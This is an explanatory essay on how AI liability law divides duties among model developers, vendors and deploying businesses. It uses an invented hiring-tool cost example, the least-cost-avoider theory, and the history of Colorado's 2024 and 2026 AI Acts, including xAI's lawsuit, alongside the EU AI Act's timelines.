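# How the law divides duties between AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems

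## The companies behind an AI system, and what counts as an adequate incentive

Most AI products involve several companies. One trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses that product, for example to screen job applicants or answer customers' questions. When the product harms someone, the cause may lie with any of these companies or with how their work fits together. Legislatures and courts then have to decide which company should have taken precautions and which should pay.

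Jurisdictions have divided duties between AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems in different ways. In 2024 Colorado passed a statute that put a duty of care on both groups for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. In May 2026, before the statute took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one. The European Union regulates AI systems through its AI Act of 2024. It has also rewritten its Product Liability Directive, under which injured people claim against manufacturers, to cover software. In the United States, many people injured by an AI product would have to rely on product liability law, which state courts have largely built up case by case.

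These laws differ in how well they assign responsibility to the companies able to prevent harm. A company that could fix a fault cheaply may leave it alone if somebody else pays for the consequences. Making a company pay for harm it cannot prevent does not stop the harm.

### From the model developer to the person affected

The chain starts with the model developer, which trains a model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Many of today's products are built on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies frequently adapt these models to particular fields. A system vendor adapts a model, its own or another company's, into a product and supplies it to others. A deployer is the business or public body that uses the product in its own work. The chain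 ends with the person affected, such as a job applicant or a patient, who usually had no say in how the system was developed or used.

Real chains can be longer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes several intermediate firms working on one model, in sequence or in parallel. (It calls these firms "deployers" and the businesses at the end "users", but usage varies between authors.) Its main point is that knowledge is divided among these companies. The model developer knows the model's limitations and common failures but not how customers will use it. Vendors tailor the model to the setting where harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less technically capable. The business at the end understands its own use best but may not know about faults that companies further up have already found. Commercial confidentiality prevents companies from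 sharing some of this knowledge. Other risks are unknown to everyone until the parts start working together.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, conclude that putting the whole burden on one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. This is a serious objection about fairness but a weaker one about incentives, because what a party knows depends partly on what it chooses to find out. A model developer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to learn what its customers are doing.

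One company can also fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both model developer and vendor because it trains models and sells its own chatbot built on them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft put into its search engine Bing. In that case, OpenAI was the model developer and Microsoft was the vendor. A bank that licenses a model and builds its own credit-scoring tool does the work of both vendor and deployer.

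Statutory labels do not match these roles exactly, and "developer" is the most likely to mislead. Colorado's 2026 Act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines a developer as a company that makes or sells a system whose output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to, or terms for, things such as a job, housing, credit, insurance or health care. In a Colorado hiring case, the developer will therefore often be the vendor that sells a résumé-screening tool to employers, and the company that trained the general-purpose model inside the tool may not count as one. A component maker is a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for that kind of system, and it does not count if someone else built the component into the system without its actual knowledge.

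The EU AI Act uses the term "provider" instead of "developer". The amended text, available in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The model developer and the vendor can therefore both be providers, one of a model and the other of a system, with different duties. In the EU, an employer that builds a screening tool purely for its own recruitment is both a provider and a deployer, because putting a system into service for one's own use is enough to make one a provider. In Colorado, the same employer is only a deployer, since the Colorado General Assembly excluded purely internal systems from the definition of a developer.

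### Duties in advance and liability afterwards

Lawmakers can try to prevent harm by setting a duty that a regulator can enforce before anyone is hurt. They can also make companies liable after harm occurs, in which case the victim sues and a court orders the company at fault to pay.

From 2027, Colorado's 2026 Act requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and risks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that duty, and must normally give a company sixty days to fix a violation that can be cured. The Act gives rejected job applicants no new right to sue, so an applicant who wants compensation has to use existing law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The applicant can win even if the company followed every documentation rule.

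A regulator can penalize a company even if no victim ever discovers its faults, but the size of the penalty need not depend on the harm. Damages match the harm more closely, but they go only to victims who learn what happened, sue and prove their case.

What a victim has to prove depends on the kind of liability. Negligence is liability for carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in American law, the victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage with a close enough legal connection. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, but a manufacturer that is strictly liable for defects is still not liable for every accident involving its product.

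When several companies are at fault, the law also needs a rule for dividing the damages. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any liable party. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. The victim's 1% is deducted first, leaving $99,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all of that from A, which may then try to recover B's share from B. Under proportionate liability, A owes $1,000 and B owes $98,000, and if B is bankrupt, the victim cannot collect the $98,000.

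Companies can agree among themselves who pays by using an indemnity, a contract promise to cover another party's liability. A vendor might promise an employer to pay any discrimination award that results from the vendor's tool. The applicant's claim stays the same, but the vendor pays the award instead of the employer.

### The least-cost avoider and the incentive test

Judges have long assessed carelessness by comparing costs. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant was careless if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) examined how well the test served the aim that the legal scholar Richard Posner had attributed to it, minimizing the combined cost of accidents and their prevention.

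They found that it could pick the wrong party. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, while the victim could prevent it for $50. If a victim's own carelessness bars any claim, as it traditionally did, the injurer may do nothing, knowing that the victim must either take the precaution or bear the loss. The victim then prevents the accident, but at a cost $45 higher than necessary. Without that bar, a victim who could prevent a different accident more cheaply than the injurer has no reason to do so.

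Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that, instead of deciding whether a precaution was worth its cost, a court should decide which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That party, the least-cost avoider, would pay for the accident whether or not it had been careless. They thought courts would usually find this decision easier, because it depends on who knew more about the risks and alternatives and does not require a judge or jury to put a price on them.

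Knowing about a danger is not enough to make someone the least-cost avoider. One example is a product that occasionally causes a user to lose a leg. Users who are warned know that the danger exists, but hardly any of them can tell whether they are among the few who will be injured, and if nothing else does the same job, they cannot act on the warning anyway. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or for a test that identifies the people at risk. When one party is better at judging a risk and another is better at acting on it, the court has to weigh their relative advantages.

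The idea needs some adapting to fit AI, because most of the article's examples involve one injurer and one victim. An AI product can have three or more companies on the injurer's side, so those companies must also be compared with one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports what appears to be a growing scholarly consensus, with many caveats, that AI developers are the least-cost avoiders rather than users or operators, though it does not argue for that view itself. Whether the developer can fix a given behaviour is a factual question, and the answer probably varies by harm.

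Finding the least-cost avoider shows who ought to act. Whether it will act depends on what it stands to lose. A party has an adequate incentive when the harm it would pay for and could prevent exceeds the cost of preventing it. If *H* is the expected harm in a year, *r* the fraction that a precaution would remove, *s* the share of the harm that the party ends up paying for and *c* the yearly cost of the precaution, the party has a reason to act when

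*s* × *r* × *H* > *c*, or equivalently *s* > *c* / (*r* × *H*).

The share *s* is a share of the total harm, which is usually larger than what courts award. If only half of the harm leads to a successful claim, a company that pays every award still bears only half of the harm. For a duty set in advance, the expected penalty replaces the damages. It equals the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator finds the breach and acts on it.

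The test leaves out commercial pressure. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the company that supplies the AI model faces no liability or direct loss of reputation, but it can still have a reason to invest in safety because its profits depend on the firms that buy from it. How much of that pressure reaches the supplier in practice is a separate question from what the law requires.

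### A hiring tool, with invented numbers

Suppose a general-purpose model ranks résumés from some groups lower than equally good résumés from others. A hundred employers use the model through hiring tools they buy from five vendors, each with twenty customers. Each employer's use causes $20,000 of expected harm a year, for a total of $2 million. These figures are invented, and all costs below are also yearly.

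The model developer can remove 80% of the harm for $300,000. That prevents $1.6 million of harm, so the developer has a reason to act only if it bears more than 18.75% of the total (300,000 divided by 1.6 million). A vendor can halve the harm at its own twenty customers for $100,000. Those customers account for $400,000 of harm, so the fix prevents $200,000, and the vendor has a reason to act only if it bears more than half of the harm they cause. An employer can halve its own harm for $12,000, for example by having staff recheck the rankings. That prevents only $10,000 of harm, so the fix isn't worth it even for an employer that bears all of the harm it causes.

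| Who acts | Spent on prevention | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| All 100 employers | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,200,000 |
| All five vendors | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Model developer alone | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Model developer and all five vendors | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |

The developer's fix alone gives the lowest total. Adding the vendors' efforts reduces the harm further, but each vendor would spend $100,000 to prevent $40,000 of harm.

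If the law puts the whole loss on the employers, nobody has a reason to act under the test, and the harm stays at $2 million. Splitting the loss does not necessarily help. If the model developer bears 15%, the vendors 45% and the employers 40%, the victims are fully compensated, but every company still does better by paying its share than by fixing anything. If the developer's share rises to 20%, it saves money by spending $300,000 on a fix, because its share of the loss falls from $400,000 to $80,000. The total cost, including the fix, then falls to $700,000.

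Under the Learned Hand test, a court that looked at each company separately would find both the developer and any vendor careless, because each had passed up a fix that cost less than the harm it would have prevented. But the court would have no ground for preferring the developer's fix, even though it costs about 19 cents per dollar of harm prevented, compared with 50 cents for the vendor's.

That advantage comes from scale, because one change to the model reaches every employer at once, at $3,000 each. Calabresi and Hirschoff make the same point in a footnote, where a $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents costs only $10 per accident. With fifteen employers instead of a hundred, the developer's fix would still cost $300,000 but would prevent only $240,000 of harm. The example also assumes that the model developer can remove most of the bias at its source, and the rest of the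 calculation depends on this.

### Two cases that come out differently

Suppose one of the hundred employers also uses the tool to choose which of its staff to dismiss, a purpose for which no vendor sold it. The vendor has probably never tested the tool on existing employees, and the employer may be the only party that knows about the new use. The employer can prevent the harm by stopping. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a similar case involving a ride-on lawnmower. A manufacturer need not design the mower to protect someone who decides to drive it along the pavement, because the driver is better placed to weigh that risk. But a warning not to mow near rocks should not free the manufacturer from liability to a passer-by hit by a flying stone, because manufacturers know that people ignore such warnings. The same distinction applies to dismissals. If buyers of hiring tools regularly use them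 on their own staff, and vendors know this, a contract term forbidding it does not make the employer the least-cost avoider.

In the other case, a pharmacy uses a customer assistant that a vendor has built on the same model, and the assistant gives a customer advice that leads to an injury. Any of the three companies might have prevented it. The model developer could have improved the model's answers about medicines, the vendor could have blocked such questions or checked the answers against a drug database, and the pharmacy could have passed the questions to a pharmacist. Which precaution would have cost least is unclear. The legal setting also differs because nobody has refused the customer a job, a loan or treatment, the kind of decision both of Colorado's Acts were aimed at. A customer who wants compensation would look to negligence or product liability law.

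### Which law is in force

Several of the most important rules do not apply yet. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 Act on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect on 30 June, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI that was pending at the signing could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

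The AI Act (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. EU legislators postponed both dates with the Digital Omnibus amendment (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Duties for developers of general-purpose models had already started in August 2025, as the AI Act had scheduled.

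| Law | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Repealed; never took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
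| EU AI Act, high-risk systems built into regulated products | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | By its terms, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026; the 1985 directive covers earlier ones |
| US product liability law | In force; mostly state case law, with no single starting date |

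## A duty of care on both developer and deployer: Colorado's 2024 Act

Governor Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024. It placed separate duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

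### The case for a duty at each stage

Developers and deployers can each cause discrimination through the choices they make. A developer chooses the training data and tests the system before selling it. A deployer decides what to use it for and how much weight its staff give to the output. A duty on deployers alone would fall on the party that knows less about the product. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the Act, told a Senate committee in August 2025 that deployers accused of discrimination may not know everything about the system they are buying, according to TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*. He worried that people would sue the deployer when the developer's system had produced the bias. He was arguing for a stricter rule by then, but his point also supports the 2024 duty.

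Business witnesses said something similar. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation testified at the same hearing that developers and deployers both "very much want to be responsible for the parts they have control over". That is close to the principle of the 2024 Act, although her coalition wanted the Act changed.

The nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology defended the Act. Its state director, Travis Hall, called the Act's contents "common-sense, baseline transparency and accountability requirements" in an email quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law*. Rodriguez named organized labor, consumer advocates and educators as his partners in the later negotiations. He asked whether a company whose AI determines who gets hired or receives medical care should "ever be held to account".

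A duty of care can also give companies a stronger incentive to prevent harm than dividing the loss does. In the hiring example, splitting the loss 15/45/40 gave no company enough reason to act. Under a duty of care, a company that has taken reasonable precautions owes nothing, and one that hasn't faces its own penalty, which need not shrink because others were careless too. In principle, both the model developer and the vendor can then have a full incentive to take precautions.

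### What developers owed

The developer's duty covered known or reasonably foreseeable risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of the system. The deployer's duty was not limited to those uses. If an employer used a hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss, the employer owed care for that use. The vendor did not, even if it knew that many of its customers did the same, because a use can be foreseeable without being intended or contracted.

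The duty to document went further than the duty of care. A developer had to give deployers a statement of the system's reasonably foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones, so a vendor might have had to warn against dismissals without having to make the tool safe for them. The file also had to include:

- summaries of the training data and the checks made on it for bias;
- known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
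- how the developer had tested the system and what it had done to reduce those risks;
- how people should use and monitor the system.

On its website, the developer had to list the types of high-risk system it offered and explain how it managed the risk of discrimination.

If a developer's own testing showed that a deployed system had caused or probably caused discrimination, the developer had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every deployer and other developer it knew to be involved. The same deadline applied when a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. In the hiring example, the other ninety-nine employers could have learned of a problem that one employer discovered. But the Act required a deployer that found discrimination to notify only the attorney general. If neither the deployer nor the attorney general told the developer, it might never have learned of the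 problem.

Developers could keep trade secrets out of the documentation, the public statement and the ninety-day report. A deployer that withheld information from a consumer as a trade secret had to say so and give its basis, but a developer that withheld information from a deployer did not have to. An employer using the developer's system might have relied on incomplete documentation without knowing it. The attorney general could demand the documentation directly from the developer, which could then mark parts of it as trade secrets.

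### What deployers owed

A deployer needed a risk-management program that was reasonable for its size and its systems, judged against a recognized standard such as the framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had to assess each system's impact every year, and again within ninety days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, its measured performance, any foreseeable discrimination and the steps taken against it, but only as far as the deployer knew or could reasonably find out. The deployer also had to conduct a separate yearly review to make sure that each system was not discriminating.

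Job applicants would have noticed other duties more. The employer had to tell them about the system before the decision. If the employer rejected them, it had to give the main reasons, explain how the system had contributed, and say what kinds of data the system had processed and where the data came from. Applicants could correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

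Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program, the assessments and the website statement. To qualify, they had to avoid training the system on their own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and pass on any suitable impact assessment from the developer. They still owed reasonable care, notices and appeals. Relieving small employers of the analysis makes sense if they cannot do it well. In the hiring example, rechecking the rankings cost an employer more than it saved. However, the Act did not require developers to complete an impact assessment, so a small employer might have had none to pass on.

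### Paperwork or repair

The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Applicants could still sue under existing discrimination law, and complying with the Act gave an employer no presumption in its favor in those suits.

In an enforcement action, a developer or deployer was presumed to have used reasonable care if it had complied with its section of the Act and any rules the attorney general added. The attorney general could rebut this presumption. Read literally, the condition is circular, because each section includes the duty of care itself. The official summary of the introduced bill, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), avoids this circularity by tying the developer's presumption to "specified provisions", such as giving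 documentation to deployers.

On that reading, a developer could earn the presumption mainly through paperwork. It had to describe what it had done to reduce bias, but no specific provision required it to reduce bias by a particular amount or to repair the model after reporting discrimination. Deployers had to do more to earn the presumption because they also had to carry out the yearly review.

The hiring example shows how much this might matter if we assume one violation per employer, the maximum fine each time, and a fix that avoids the fine entirely. Each company then has a reason to act if the yearly chance of a penalty is higher than the figure in the last column.

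| Company | Yearly cost of its fix | Maximum fine | Chance of a penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $300,000 | $2,000,000 | 15% |
| One vendor | $100,000 | $400,000 | 25% |
| One employer | $12,000 | $20,000 | 60% |

If the chance of a penalty is 20%, the model developer expects to pay $400,000 in fines and saves money by repairing the model. If a complete file and the presumption that comes with it cut the chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to $200,000, and it is cheaper to leave the model alone. Counting every affected applicant as a separate violation would raise the fines many times over and could make the repair worthwhile again. The result depends heavily on how courts would have counted violations and how often the attorney general would have sued.

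Two provisions encouraged developers to fix discriminatory systems. A ninety-day report would have left a written record that the developer knew about the discrimination, and a developer that then did nothing could hardly have relied on the presumption for long. But the report depended on somebody discovering the problem, and the Act did not expressly require developers to keep testing after release. A developer that stopped testing would have had less to report, although it still owed a duty of care against reasonably foreseeable risks.

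The Act also gave developers and deployers a defense if they could prove that they had found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Unlike the presumption, the defense required a cure, but the Act did not define what counted as one. An employer could perhaps have cured its own violation by dropping the tool, while the model went on producing biased rankings elsewhere.

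### Whether the Act covered the model developer

These figures are based on the assumption that the Act applied to the company that trained the general-purpose model. The enacted text doesn't mention general-purpose models, and there are reasonable arguments for and against applying the Act to that company.

The Act defined an AI system broadly enough to include a model that ranks résumés. A developer was anyone doing business in Colorado who developed or substantially modified an AI system. The Act also required a developer to give its documentation to "the deployer or other developer" of a high-risk system, so legislators expected some systems to have more than one developer. According to Colorado Capitol Watch, a failed 2025 bill would have exempted certain people who offer AI systems with open model weights. This suggests that the Act covered model developers, who would otherwise have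 had little need for an exemption.

On the other side, the duties applied only to developers of high-risk systems, and whether a system was high-risk depended on what it did when deployed. In the hiring example, the employer deploys the vendor's tool. A model developer could argue that it had developed only an ingredient. It could add that the Act's exemption for research covers a "system or model", which suggests that legislators knew the difference and put the duties on systems alone. (An earlier amendment by the Colorado General Assembly did mention a general-purpose model, but in a definition of synthetic content, so its absence from the final text proves little.)

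Even a model developer covered by the Act owed a duty of care only for its model's intended and contracted uses. No court ruled on how this limit applied, but a developer that marketed its model for recruitment would have had a weak defense. The defense would have been much stronger for a developer whose terms of service prohibited using the model for hiring decisions, even if the developer knew that vendors ignored the terms.

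It matters a lot for the incentive test, because in the hiring example the five vendors' fixes together cost more than the model developer's single fix and prevent less harm.

### The August 2025 deal

Polis had reservations when he signed the bill, and in June 2024 he, the attorney general and the sponsors published a letter calling for changes, according to Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*, a commentary for the American Bar Association. Attempts to amend or delay the Act failed in the spring of 2025. In August, Polis put the Act on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to close a budget gap. More than a hundred companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill.

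That bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency* (2025), would have removed the duty of care and the impact assessments. In exchange, it would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated. An applicant who won a discrimination case against an employer could then have collected the award from the system's vendor. A developer could have avoided liability by proving that the deployer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that the developer either could not have foreseen it or had specifically prohibited it.

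On Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez proposed replacing these exceptions. TSS Colorado reported that under his amendment, a developer would share liability if the deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, or in a way the developer intended or reasonably anticipated, or without materially altering its output through the deployer's own data and judgment. A court would set each party's percentage of fault, and a party that paid more than its share could recover from the other. Rodriguez withdrew the amendment to continue negotiating. By Monday morning a tentative deal was falling apart, mainly over liability, according to The Colorado Sun.

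Rodriguez blamed the largest technology companies. He told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 Act, took her name off the bill in protest when it was reduced to a delay. The Colorado Sun later quoted her as saying of the technology companies, "They don't want to be responsible."

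The industry argued that developers would be held liable for decisions they did not make. Its negotiators gave the example of hiring, where a developer does not choose whom to employ and often cannot see enough of a customer's data to tell whether the choice was unlawful. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the provision "harmful" and warned of higher legal risks for all businesses, so Rodriguez's description of business as part of the deal was at best incomplete. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer in the governor's technology office, also told senators that the clause could expose the state to substantial liability for misuse by vendors.

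Developers had some reason to worry about the amendment's wording. Its three conditions were alternatives, so a developer could have been liable for a heavily customized tool as long as the employer used it for its advertised purpose. But the disagreement was about more than the wording. Rodriguez asked Adams Price, who chaired the board of the Colorado Technology Association, about a narrower case, in which nobody had modified the system, the customer used it as intended, and it still caused harm. "Someone should have liability," Price answered, but the developer should not be jointly and severally liable even then. Under the incentive test, the case for making the developer pay is strongest in that situation.

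Rodriguez complained that the industry would rather return to the 2024 Act than accept the compromise. If he was right, companies that had called the Act unworkable still preferred its duty, which only the attorney general could enforce, over liability for victims' awards. But they may also have expected another chance to weaken the Act before it took effect, so their preference is not reliable evidence of which rule they feared more.

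Rodriguez replaced the contents of his bill with a provision postponing the Act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

The 2024 Act contains no clause imposing joint and several liability, although one law firm has since said that it does. It gives enforcement to the attorney general alone and creates no private right to sue. The clause appears in the 2025 bill as introduced, and Simon counts it among the additions that failed. The mistake is easy to make because the introduced and enacted versions of that bill have the same number.

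### xAI's lawsuit and the repeal

On 9 April 2026, xAI, which develops the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. xAI argued that the Act would force developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes the company as calling the Act "unconstitutionally vague" because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system". xAI evidently thought the Act might apply to a model developer, though a company challenging a law has an incentive to read it broadly.

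The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because deployers afraid of liability would adjust their systems to remove differences between groups before any court had found those differences unlawful. The Act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, but companies would have had to predict what a court would find unlawful. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

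On 27 April, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of all parties. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that the joint motion cited the possibility that legislators would soon replace or amend the Act. Legislators passed a replacement within weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the impact assessments, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes, but kept narrower documentation and notice duties. Given two years of failed negotiations, the lawsuit was at most one cause of the repeal.

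The case is still open, and the order also covers the replacement Act. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, or within fourteen days after the ruling. This protects all companies, not only xAI. xAI must file the request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules for the new Act. Those rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). In mid-November, the court's docket showed no request from xAI. The new duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027, but unless the court changes its order, the attorney general will not be able to enforce them immediately.

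## The developer informs and the deployer answers for the decision: Colorado's 2026 Act

The 2026 Act came out of a working group that Governor Polis set up in October 2025. The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, and legislators adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Senator Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement. Representative Titone added her name to the 2026 bill after taking it off the 2025 bill in protest.

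The new Act imposes no duty of care, but it requires the developer to tell the deployer what it knows about the system. The deployer must tell the person affected how it used the system and reconsider an unfavorable decision on request. If the decision was discriminatory, the victim sues under existing laws, and the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer.

### The case for the split

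The sponsors' side presented this division as fair. A press release from the Colorado House Democrats put the liability provisions under the heading "Ensuring balanced responsibility and liability" and stressed that both developers and deployers could be liable under existing law.

Colorado already prohibits employers from discriminating, whether or not they use software. On this view, a separate duty of care for AI gives companies another standard to interpret but prohibits nothing new. Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomes the move from vague standards to "bright-line rules". A company can check whether it has sent a document or a notice, but it could not be sure a court would find its care reasonable.

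The Act also resolves the industry's main objection to the 2025 deal, because it divides fault so that a vendor no longer risks paying for its customer's share of it. Rodriguez still got part of what he wanted, because the Act names the developer as a possible defendant.

### Who counts as a developer

The Act regulates technology that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for use in decisions about people. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, point out that even a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would qualify. A system is covered when its output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome.

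Developers include vendors of covered systems, makers of components for those systems, and companies that deliberately change a system so that it becomes covered. The change has to alter the system's purpose. An employer that retrains a vendor's hiring tool on its own staff records and makes its bias worse remains only a deployer, because it has changed how the tool performs but not the tool's purpose.

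A model developer has several ways to stay outside the definition. One is the exemption for a component that someone else builds into a covered system without the component maker's "actual knowledge". This can protect even a company that marketed the component for automated decision tools and had reason to suspect it was in a covered one, as long as the company did not actually know. The Act leaves open whether a company loses the exemption only if it knows about the particular product, or also if it knows generally that vendors are building hiring tools on its model. If it must know about the particular product, a model developer with thousands of customers has a reason not to ask what they are building.

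Another exemption protects an earlier developer when an unaffiliated company modifies the developer's system and changes its intended use. If a vendor turns a general writing assistant into a résumé screener, the vendor takes on the developer's duties in place of the assistant's maker.

The Act also exempts chatbots that give consumers information or answer their questions, on two conditions. The supplier's acceptable-use policy must prohibit using the output in consequential decisions, and the chatbot must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such use. The words "by a person" are ambiguous. If they include the supplier's customer, the Act covers a chatbot that an employer deliberately configures to rank applicants. If they mean only the supplier, a chatbot with the right policy stays exempt even when an employer ignores the policy, and the employer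 may then owe applicants no notice. The first reading fits the Act as a whole much better.

### What the developer must document

A developer must describe the system's intended uses, its known harmful or inappropriate uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, and the system's known limitations and risks. It must also provide instructions for using and monitoring the system and for human review, and any information the deployer needs for its own notices. These duties apply only if someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions.

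This is less than the 2024 Act required. Developers no longer have to describe their work on bias or report discrimination within ninety days. But the 2026 Act closes one gap by requiring a developer that withholds information to tell the deployer that it has done so.

Most of the list depends on what the developer knows, and the Act does not require developers to test anything. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the attorney general's office asked for views on whether developers should have to disclose any testing, their methods and the results. The firm thought fuller disclosure could help employers choose between tools. But the rules on developer disclosures in the first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), did not require developers to disclose this information.

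Developers must also give notice of material updates "within a reasonable time". A material update is one that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to affect the system's output or performance in its intended use. Changes to the model's parameters or default settings can qualify. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that they have been published. A vendor that builds on another company's model owes its customers notice of material updates, but if the model developer falls outside the definition, it has no duty under the Act to tell the vendor that the model has changed.

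### What the deployer owes the person affected

Before a covered system influences a decision about an applicant, the employer must tell the applicant that it uses the system. A prominent public notice or a nearby link is enough. If the outcome is bad for the applicant, the employer has thirty days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also offer a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. A rejected applicant can therefore identify the tool's vendor, which they would need to do before suing it.

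Applicants can correct factual errors in their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the model ranks an applicant too low because of her sex, she has no factual error to correct, but she can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

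Small employers have all of these duties too, because the Act applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

In the hiring example, human review resembles the employer's own fix, in which staff rechecked the rankings and the work cost more than the harm it prevented. Review under the Act costs less because only applicants who complain get it, but it leaves the other rankings unchanged. An employer that overturns ten rejections does not have to tell the vendor, and the model will rank the next group of applicants the same way.

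### Section 6-1-1707, clause by clause

Section 6-1-1707 governs liability when a covered system contributes to unlawful discrimination. Under its first clause, a developer or a deployer "may be held liable" in a suit under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, but the Act creates no new private right to sue. These provisions are easy to reconcile when existing law already covers the defendant, but harder when the defendant is a vendor that was never going to employ the applicant. Courts will have to decide whether the clause extends discrimination law to such vendors or only confirms liability they already had. The narrower reading would remove much of the developer's incentive to prevent discrimination.

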